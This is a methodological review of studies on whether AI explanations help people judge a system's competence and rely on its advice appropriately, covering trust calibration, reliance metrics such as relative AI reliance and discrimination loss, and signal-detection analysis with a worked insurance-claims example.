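A user may know a system's overall accuracy but not which tasks it handles badly. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people identify those tasks. The study used two visual question answering (VQA) models, which answer questions about a picture. One, SVQA, was an older design. The researchers built the other, SOBERT, which also used information about individual objects in the picture. Both models did best on questions about actions and worst on counting.

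| Kind of question | Accuracy of SVQA | Accuracy of SOBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.2% | 88.4% |
| Attributes, such as colour | 70.8% | 86.6% |
| Objects | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Counting | 45.8% | 60.1% |

Each model had two groups of ten participants. Both groups saw the model's five most likely answers, their probabilities and a measure of the model's overall confidence. One group also saw an attention map, a type of heat map. Participants worked through 25 blocks of four questions, one of each kind. After each block they ranked the four kinds by how well the model seemed to do, and the researchers correlated these rankings with the true order.

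By the end, the correlation for SOBERT was 0.921 with attention maps and 0.611 without. For SVQA it was 0.805 with maps and 0.757 without, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). Participants with maps also improved faster in the early blocks for both models. Even without maps, participants ranked the tasks fairly well from the answers and probabilities.

With ten people in each group, a few unusually good or bad judges could account for much of the difference between the groups. The two models also had the same order of strengths, so anyone who assumed that counting is hard and recognising actions is easy would have done well with both. Researchers could measure these assumptions by asking people to rank the system's abilities before they see it. A stronger test would include a model with unexpected strengths and weaknesses, such as one that counts well but often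 mistakes one action for another.

The rankings also don't show whether participants thought one model was better than the other. Participants ranked tasks within one model, so someone could have ranked them perfectly for both models without realising that SOBERT was better at everything. Asking for a percentage for each kind of question would have shown how good they thought each model was.

### Hiding a fault from the users

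Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, gave models a known fault and tested whether explanations revealed it. They also used visual question answering, with models trained to write a one-sentence reason for each answer. For half of the items, they secretly converted the picture to greyscale before giving it to the model, while participants always saw it in colour.

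Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the written explanations. Each participant judged 32 items, some photographs and some computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the system correctly recognised colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. The researchers chose only items that the model answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so that they could attribute the errors to the missing colour.

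If explanations reveal a system's limits, people who read them should rate the greyscale system low on colour in particular. The table shows the mean ratings for the greyscale items, averaged over the four combinations of model and picture collection.

| Ability | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
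| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour, the ability the system lacked. Both the participants who saw explanations and those who saw only the answers rated colour lower than the other three abilities. The average gap was 0.37 points with explanations and 0.26 without them. Explanations may therefore have made participants slightly more sensitive to which ability was missing, while making their ratings too high overall.

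The explanations show why. In one, the model received a greyscale picture but justified its answer by mentioning "a large yellow shiny cylinder". It had probably picked up the colour from the question, which asked about yellow objects. A participant who read this had some reason to think that the system could detect yellow.

However, participants had little chance to discover a system's consistent faults. Each participant saw a mixture of models and of colour and greyscale items, and judged every item separately. Someone who saw 32 answers in a row from the same greyscale system might have noticed that its mistakes all involved colour. Sieker and colleagues deliberately mixed the items so that participants would not get used to one pattern, but a buyer trying out a single product does see many answers in a row from the same system. The experiment is better evidence of how one explanation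 affects people's impression of a system than of what they learn from many explanations.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed participants questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated two scores from these estimates.

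The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures level. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the proportion of its answers that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − proportion correct|

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means discrimination is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

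A user can score well on ECE and badly on AUC, or the reverse. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. A user who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has an ECE of 0, the best possible score, but an AUC of 0.5, because her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another user gives every right answer a 60% chance and every wrong answer a 50% chance. His AUC is 1 because he rates every right answer above every wrong one, but he badly underrates the system overall, and his ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42.

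Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. About 40 people judged each model, each on 40 questions. The researchers also calculated the probability each model assigned to its answer, which participants did not see.

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
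|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong. The models' own probabilities contained useful information about this, but people learned little of it from the explanations. Participants also had much larger calibration errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because participants were overconfident. Those who thought they knew a subject well were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers, with an AUC of 0.600 against 0.579 for the others.

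The overconfidence partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers wanted to cover all levels of model confidence, so they included a larger share of difficult questions than a random sample would have. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. People who expected the models to do as well as they do on everyday questions would have overestimated their accuracy. If people keep giving high estimates while models become more accurate, the calibration error will shrink without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. Researchers who compare an old system with a new one therefore need the AUC as well as the calibration error.

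In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The mean AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest versions, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

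The wording of uncertainty was more useful. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". To simulate a system whose wording reflects its confidence, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved. But people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because participants who suspected an error seldom knew the right answer. That may still be enough for a buyer, who can send doubtful cases to an expert.

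### Following trust as it changes

More recent studies measure trust at several points. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examines what happens when lay users learn about a medical AI system's limitations. Researchers first asked participants how readily they trust AI in general, then measured their trust in this system after they had read about it. During the prediction task, participants rated their trust and estimated the system's accuracy, and the researchers compared both with its measured performance. The early questions help separate people who trust any AI from people who respond to this one. The researchers also tested what participants knew about AI and recognising skin cancer, since a knowledgeable person may judge accuracy from the answers alone.

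Researchers can also record trust after every step, but then they have to match the ratings to the system's accuracy at the right steps. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed where each row of the log pairs a chatbot's latest behaviour with the user's rating from the step before. If the chatbot makes a mistake at step 5, the user's reaction appears in row 6, perhaps next to a correct answer. An analyst who compared trust and accuracy row by row could conclude that people trust the chatbot when it is wrong and distrust it when it is right. Shifting the ratings back by one row puts each reaction next to the behaviour that prompted it.

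## Measuring reliance on individual answers

Once the company has bought its software, a claims handler has to decide many times a day whether to follow it. Asking her how much she relies on it is a poor way to measure how often she follows it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Researchers who want to measure reliance therefore record what people decide after seeing each answer and compare that decision with the correct answer.

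### When to show the advice

In a concurrent protocol, participants see the case and the AI's advice together and give one answer. In a sequential protocol, they answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Psychologists, who call the sequential protocol a judge-advisor system, used it to study human advice long before AI researchers adopted it. Raees and Papangelis found the sequential protocol in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Four used the concurrent protocol, so at least two used both.

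The concurrent protocol is closer to ordinary work, because most software shows its answer straight away. It measures how often people's answers match right and wrong advice, but not whether the advice influenced them. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it without seeing the AI's.

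Researchers can estimate how much an AI's advice influences participants' answers by asking another group to answer the same cases without it. Suppose that, on the cases the AI gets wrong, 80% of answers are wrong in the group with advice and 50% are wrong in the group without it. The advice then accounts for about 30 percentage points of the error rate. This estimate applies to the whole group and doesn't show which participants the AI misled.

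The sequential protocol does show this, because it records each person's own answer to each case. But answering first may change how people treat the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues used this protocol as one of three ways to make people think before accepting advice, and found that such methods reduced over-reliance. People may therefore over-rely on advice less in a sequential study than they would at work.

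### Agreeing, switching and being right

Suppose a handler decides whether to pay or investigate each of 100 claims, sees the software's answer, and decides again. Her first answers and the software's compare as follows.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler's first answer right | 50 | 10 |
| Handler's first answer wrong | 30 | 10 |

She is right on 60 claims when she works alone, and the software is right on 80. There are only two possible decisions, so they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, and they disagree on the other 40 claims. When they agree, she keeps her answer. The software is right on 30 of the 40 disagreements, and she switches to its answer on 21 of them. She is right on the other 10, where she keeps her answer on 4 and wrongly switches on 6.

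She ends up right on 50 + 21 + 4 = 75 claims, up from 60 on her own. She would have been right on 80 if she had always followed the software, and on 90 if she had chosen correctly every time they disagreed.

Raees and Papangelis list several ways to score this behaviour.

| Measure | Calculation | Handler's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 87/100 = 87% |
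| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 27/40 = 67.5% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final answers after an initial disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 25/40 = 62.5% |
| Over-reliance | right first answers changed to wrong ones after advice ÷ initial disagreements | 6/40 = 15% |
| Under-reliance | wrong final answers despite right advice ÷ initial disagreements | 9/40 = 22.5% |

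The agreement fraction does not measure whether her reliance was appropriate. On 60 of the 87 claims where her final answer matched the software's, she had given that answer before seeing the software's. She switched to the software's answer on the other 27, and the effect on her score depends on which claims those were. If she had made all 27 switches on claims where the software was right, she would have answered 87 claims correctly. If she had made 17 on those claims and 10 on claims where only she was right, she would have answered 67 correctly. In both cases, her agreement fraction would have been 87% and her switch fraction 67.5%.

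Accuracy after initial disagreement takes correctness into account, but it doesn't show whether she followed the software too readily or not readily enough. Her 62.5% could also seem reasonable, although she would have scored 75% by following the software every time.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that measure these errors separately:

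relative AI reliance = cases where the user switches to the right answer / cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the user keeps the right answer / cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

The handler's relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The best possible value of each is 1.

Both ratios leave out cases where the user's initial answer matched the AI's. If her final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If her final answer is different, Schemmer and colleagues regard the result as a matter of collaboration, not reliance.

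The ratios lead directly to the handler's final accuracy. As long as she never changes an answer that the software agrees with, the number of claims she gets right is:

50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

Relative AI reliance affects the handler's accuracy three times as much as relative self-reliance here, because there are three times as many claims where only the software is right as claims where only she is right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when people do better with the AI than either would alone. To meet this standard with a relative self-reliance of 0.40, the handler would have to switch to the software's answer on at least 27 of the 30 claims where only the software is right.

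The two ratios are best read together, because random switching gives ratios that add up to about 1, whatever the switching rate. For example, someone who switches at random on 70% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 0.70 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.30. The handler's ratios add up to 1.10, so she was only slightly better than random at recognising when to switch. Random switching at her overall rate would have given her 73.5 right answers on average, compared with the 75 she got.

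Researchers can also express this ability as d′. Because she accepts or rejects one piece of advice at a time, the formula has no √2:

d′ = z(switch rate when the AI is right) − z(switch rate when the AI is wrong)

Her switch rates are 70% and 60%, which gives a d′ of 0.27.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answers, and the others also saw highlighted words.

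Without highlights, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Participants therefore switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements where the AI was right and 28% where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but it can also come from stubbornness. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly.

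A score that combines the ratios can improve simply because people accept more advice. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases, and people start following it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. Following more right advice raises the share of appropriate responses by 4 points, and following more wrong advice lowers it by 1, for a net gain of 3. Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

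### Three views of the same decision

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which ignores the user's first answer and considers only whether she ended up accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Another ten take the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take the dominance view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the user is beneficial or harmful.

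Suppose the handler wants to pay a fraudulent claim, the software also recommends paying it, and she does. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance because she accepted wrong advice. The appropriateness view excludes it because she would have made the same mistake without the software. The dominance view classifies it as "detrimental reliance".

Such cases can greatly affect the results. The software was wrong on 20 of the handler's 100 claims, and her final answer matched the software's on 16 of them. By the traditional view, she over-relied on 80% of wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues would drop the ten claims on which she was already wrong, leaving 6 errors out of 10, or 60%. The over-reliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's list divides the same 6 errors by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. Researchers who report a rate of over-reliance should therefore state which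 cases they counted and what they divided them by.

The dominance view comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who express the AI's influence as two odds ratios. Casolin and colleagues set out the formulas, in which N is the total number of cases with AI advice:

automation bias = [D/(N − D)] / [K/(N − K)], where D is how often the user drops a right answer for wrong advice and K is how often she keeps it

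detrimental algorithmic aversion = [W/(N − W)] / [S/(N − S)], where W is how often the user keeps a wrong answer despite right advice and S is how often she switches to the right one

For the handler, automation bias is (6/94)/(4/96), or 1.53. A value above 1 means wrong advice drew her away from right answers more often than she resisted it. Her detrimental algorithmic aversion is (9/91)/(21/79), or 0.37. A value below 1 means right advice corrected her more often than she ignored it. Both ratios depend partly on cases where she already agreed with the AI, so its advice could not change her mind. Adding 100 such cases would raise the second ratio to 0.40, even though she handled every disagreement the same way.

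The evidence in the review is also narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies used mostly lay people or crowd workers, and about 45% of the studies gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Experienced claims handlers may rely on advice quite differently from these participants. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

Almost all of the studies asked participants to choose from a list of possible answers, and only one asked for a number. For numerical answers, such as the cost of a repair, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moved towards the AI's figure:

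weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If the handler first estimates $1,000, the software's estimate is $2,000, and she settles on $1,500, the weight is 0.5. Like the switch fraction, it measures how much she relied on the software, but not whether she should have. Reliance on a language model's written answers is even harder to assess, because they often have no single correct version to compare with.

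### How much people rely, and when

The handler did better with the software than alone, but worse than the software did by itself, which suggests she should have followed it more. Yet when the software was wrong and her own answer was right, she usually followed the software, which suggests she should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such apparent contradictions arise because the usual definition of reliance does not separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it.

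They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. For the handler, this is the switch fraction of 67.5%. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses whichever answer has the better expected payoff. If every right answer is worth one point, the comparison needs four scores:

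- The baseline is what she would get by always following the software or always following herself, whichever is better. Here it is 80.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. It is 90 if there is enough information to choose correctly every time.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible at the handler's own reliance level. If all of her 27 switches had been correct, she would have scored 87.
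- Her actual score is 75.

The handler lost 90 − 87 = 3 points because her reliance level was wrong, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She lost another 87 − 75 = 12 points because she switched on the wrong claims, which they call discrimination loss. To make studies comparable, they divide both by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 10, which gives 0.3 and 1.2.

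The ideal reliance level is 75%, because the software is right on 30 of the 40 disagreements. The handler relied on it slightly too little, but her main problem was failing to tell the claims apart. She could still improve her score without learning to recognise the software's mistakes. If she followed it every time, her score would rise from 75 to 80, with her discrimination loss falling to zero and her reliance loss rising to 10 points. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

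The benchmark of 90 is unrealistic if the claims don't contain enough information to show who is right. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a form is typed or handwritten. The software is right in 26 of the 28 disagreements over typed forms and 4 of the 12 over handwritten forms. The best policy is to follow the software on typed forms and the handler on handwritten ones, which gives 50 + 26 + 8 = 84 right answers. Against this benchmark, the handler lost 9 points instead of 15.

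Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they assume the rational decision-maker knew the observed outcomes in advance. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check that the results hold on data they set aside.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either would have done alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance was the cause. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

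In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. Someone who always followed the AI would have come close to the best possible score, so the experiment could show little about how well people combine its judgement with their own. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting people's unaided answers in a pilot study and calculating the baseline and the benchmark before they recruit anyone else.

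Discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. In a study of 249 people answering logic questions, He et al. found that those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. A tutorial with feedback made people's self-assessments more accurate, but those who had underestimated themselves then relied on the AI less appropriately. A study of reliance should therefore ask participants to estimate their own scores as well as the AI's.

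### When the scores mislead

Both ratios from Schemmer and colleagues depend on which cases the user and the AI disagree about. Suppose a trainee and an experienced handler can each recognise 90% of their easy mistakes and 40% of their hard ones when the software corrects them. The trainee makes 20 easy mistakes and 10 hard ones, so his relative AI reliance is (18 + 4)/30, or 73%. The experienced handler makes only the 10 hard mistakes, so hers is 40%, even though she uses advice just as well as he does on mistakes of the same difficulty.

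To avoid this, researchers can compare people on the same claims and include each claim's difficulty in the statistical model. They should also publish the four counts in the handler's first table, so readers can see how many cases each ratio is based on.

These numbers are often small. If a participant sees 20 claims with the same mix as in the example, she will be right and the software wrong on only two of them, on average. About one participant in eight will have no such claims, so her relative self-reliance will be undefined. Even the full 100 claims provide only ten such cases, and a result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. A mixed-effects model that uses every disagreement will give more reliable results than averaging the participants' ratios.

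Schemmer and colleagues reduced the problem by including many of the AI's mistakes. But the AI was right on eight reviews and wrong on eight, and participants were right about 55% of the time, so each of a person's ratios still depended on about four reviews. Including so many mistakes also makes the AI look less competent than it normally is, and people who notice them may start to reject more of its advice. Researchers can still use the ratios to predict people's accuracy with the AI's usual mix of right and wrong answers, but they have to assume that people would switch at the same rates if mistakes were rarer.

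Judging each decision by its outcome also rewards luck. Suppose the software is right on 90% of typed claims and the handler on 70%, and nothing else about a claim helps her choose. She should then follow the software whenever they disagree about one. But when the software is wrong, following it counts as over-reliance under the usual measures, and ignoring it on a whim would have counted as good judgement. Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who call this outcome-graded reliance and recommend strategy-graded reliance instead, which depends on whose answer was more likely to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is fairer to the handler, but researchers need enough data to estimate those probabilities for each kind of case.

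In a sequential study, people may also stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, which would lower their relative AI reliance and raise their relative self-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that used both protocols. Participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others answered before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first were closer to the ideal reliance level, but slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

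To learn how people will use software that shows its answers immediately, researchers should test some participants with the concurrent protocol. If those participants accept many more of the software's mistakes than the sequential group does on the same cases, the sequential results understate over-reliance.

### Swapping in a weaker system

All of these measures describe how someone uses one system. To test whether reliance reflects competence, researchers can replace that system with a weaker one, as Jacovi and colleagues proposed for testing trust, and see whether people follow the weaker one less.

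Suppose the handler switches from system A, the software in the example, to system B, which is right on only 60 of 100 claims. She and B are both right on 40 claims and both wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 40, and B is right on half of those, so the ideal reliance level falls from 75% to 50%. The table shows what might happen depending on whether she notices that B is weaker.

| | System A | System B, not noticed | System B, noticed |
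|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the system is right | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Switches when the system is wrong | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Switch fraction | 67.5% | 65% | 40% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 62% | 62% |

Her final accuracy with B is 62% whether or not she notices that B is less competent. B is right on exactly half of the questions where it disagrees with her, so when she follows it less often, she gives up as many right answers as wrong ones. We can therefore tell whether she has noticed only from how often she switches to B's answer.

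The switch fraction falls slightly even if she doesn't notice that B is weaker, because B's advice is wrong more often and she is a little less likely to follow wrong advice. Researchers should therefore compare her switch rates for A and B separately for right and wrong advice. If both rates are lower for B, she is following the weaker system less in general, which is a system-level judgement. The gap between her switch rates for right and wrong advice measures how well she makes case-level judgements. This gap is 10 points in all three columns, so she has learned to be more cautious with B without getting much better at spotting its mistakes.

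In this example, the handler disagrees with both systems on 40 claims. People usually disagree more often with the weaker system, and that alone may make them suspicious of it. B's mistakes may also be more obvious than A's. In either case, her switch rates could fall even if she learned nothing from the explanations.

The same-answer rule from the pairwise experiments solves both problems. Researchers can select test claims on which A and B give the same advice, right on some and wrong on others, and show one group A's explanations and another group B's. Both groups then see the same claims and advice, so a difference in how often they switch must come from the explanations. If participants have used the systems before the test, the difference could also come from what they learned then. Researchers should wait until the end of the study to tell participants whether their answers were right,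 because earlier feedback would let them judge the systems by results.

Researchers can also have each participant use both systems, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. Participants may get tired or grow used to accepting advice, so half should start with A and half with B. Announcing that the software has changed may also make people more careful, whatever the new version is like. To measure this, researchers can make the same announcement to some participants without changing the system. If reliance falls by 15 points when B replaces A and by 5 points when the system stays the same, the weaker system accounts for only 10 of the 15 points.

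Repeating the swap with an answers-only group would show how much of that fall comes from the explanations.

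## Testing whether explanations inform or persuade

Suppose a vendor adds explanations to its claims software, and claims handlers start accepting more of its correct recommendations. The explanations may have helped them recognise correct recommendations, or may only have made them more willing to accept any recommendation. Researchers can't tell which happened unless they also measure how often the handlers accept incorrect recommendations.

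### Hits, false alarms and response bias

When people accept or reject one answer at a time, the hit rate is the share of right answers they accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. Researchers can use these rates to calculate d′, as with the handler's switch rates, and a score for response bias, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

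A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The bias score c is 0 when people accept right answers as often as they reject wrong ones. It is negative when they lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

In the invented results below, three groups of handlers judge the same decisions. One group sees no explanation, one sees explanation P, and one sees explanation Q.

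| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Explanation P | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Explanation Q | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Explanation P only persuades. Handlers who see it accept more right decisions, but they are no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Explanation Q informs handlers and hardly changes their general readiness to accept decisions. Real explanations can inform and persuade at the same time.

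Accuracy, like a score that combines the two reliance ratios, can improve simply because people accept more advice. If the software is right on 90% of claims, handlers correctly judge 69% of its decisions without an explanation, 79% with Q and 80.5% with P. If it is right on only half, the figures are 65%, 75% and 62.5%, so handlers judge less accurately with P than with no explanation.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

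By 2021, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI scored 87.0% by itself.

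Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 law school admission questions (the part of the study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and an argument of one or two sentences for the questions. Each condition had about 100 participants.

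Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, workers were right 89% of the time with the AI's confidence alone and 88% when highlights showed the evidence for its answer. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

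The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task, and learned to be wary because they found out after each review whether they had been right.

The results for wrong advice depend on few cases, because the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the law questions. The law questions were also an especially hard test of whether explanations inform people. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer and kept the tone and length the same, so the arguments for wrong answers were as polished as those for right ones. An AI's own arguments for wrong answers might contain more signs that the answers are wrong.

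Another version highlighted the evidence for both a positive and a negative verdict. A pilot study suggested that this made people less inclined to accept wrong recommendations, presumably because they considered the alternative. In the main experiment, however, accuracy did not differ significantly between showing both sides and showing one.

Explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw plausible explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song's lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI, yet the group reported more trust in it.

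However, the group that later saw explanations had guessed 70% of the songs correctly before seeing any predictions, compared with 63% in the other group, so its members had better reason to keep their own answers. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and highlights the path. A person can trace the highlighted path in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, whereas without the highlight she would have to solve the maze herself or take the AI's word.

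Even this explanation can only confirm that there is a way through. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, another path may still work. How much a path helps also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a path to its chosen exit proves little, but the shortest paths to all three would let a person compare them.

Most explanations don't let users check whether a decision is right. Suppose software rejects an insurance claim. If it quotes the policy clause that excludes flood damage, the claims handler can compare the clause with the claim. If it instead lists the postcode and the amount as the factors that counted most, the handler learns something about how the software works but can't use that to check the decision.

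As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people working with an AI did better than either did alone. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these tasks, and the combination did better in all five. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

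This pattern is striking but open to two objections. First, Fok and Weld acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree, so a reviewer who knows how a study turned out could easily classify a borderline case to fit the theory. Written arguments, for example, appear in both groups. Second, their standard of success is stricter than an improvement in discrimination. If an AI is right 95% of the time, people may still do worse than the AI alone even when an explanation helps them spot some of its mistakes. Failing this standard therefore doesn't prove that an explanation was uninformative.

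An explanation can also reveal a mistake even if it doesn't let the user verify the answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld accept this but think it seldom helps. An AI can give a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong diagnosis. It can also give a bad reason for a correct one, which may lead the doctor to reject it. Even if she avoids that error, she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

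Their argument covers only judgements about individual cases. They say that explanations may well help people predict how a model will do on new cases, which is what the claims manager needs to know. She can't tell from a heat map centred on a date stamp whether one claim was decided correctly, but she can see that the product may fail on others.

### Sources and inconsistencies

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested one way to make answers easier to check. They asked 308 people eight two-choice questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question, half of them wrongly. ChatGPT had written Theta's answers and explanations in advance. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both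 and some with neither.

Kim and colleagues measured how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
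| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely. The d′ values are therefore useful for comparing the four displays, but not for judging how well people detect errors in general.

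Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also raised d′ by 0.17, but this could easily be chance, since the standard error is about 0.16 if all judgements were independent. Sources alone raised d′ by 0.49, about three standard errors, and made people slightly less inclined to agree overall. The researchers' own analysis also found that the effect of sources on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

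When Theta's answer came with sources but no explanation, people opened a source in only about 28% of cases. Those cases could account for much of the benefit, since agreement with wrong answers fell by only 10 percentage points. The researchers found the sources to be real, relevant and generally accurate. Results might differ for a language model that invents sources or cites pages that don't support its answer.

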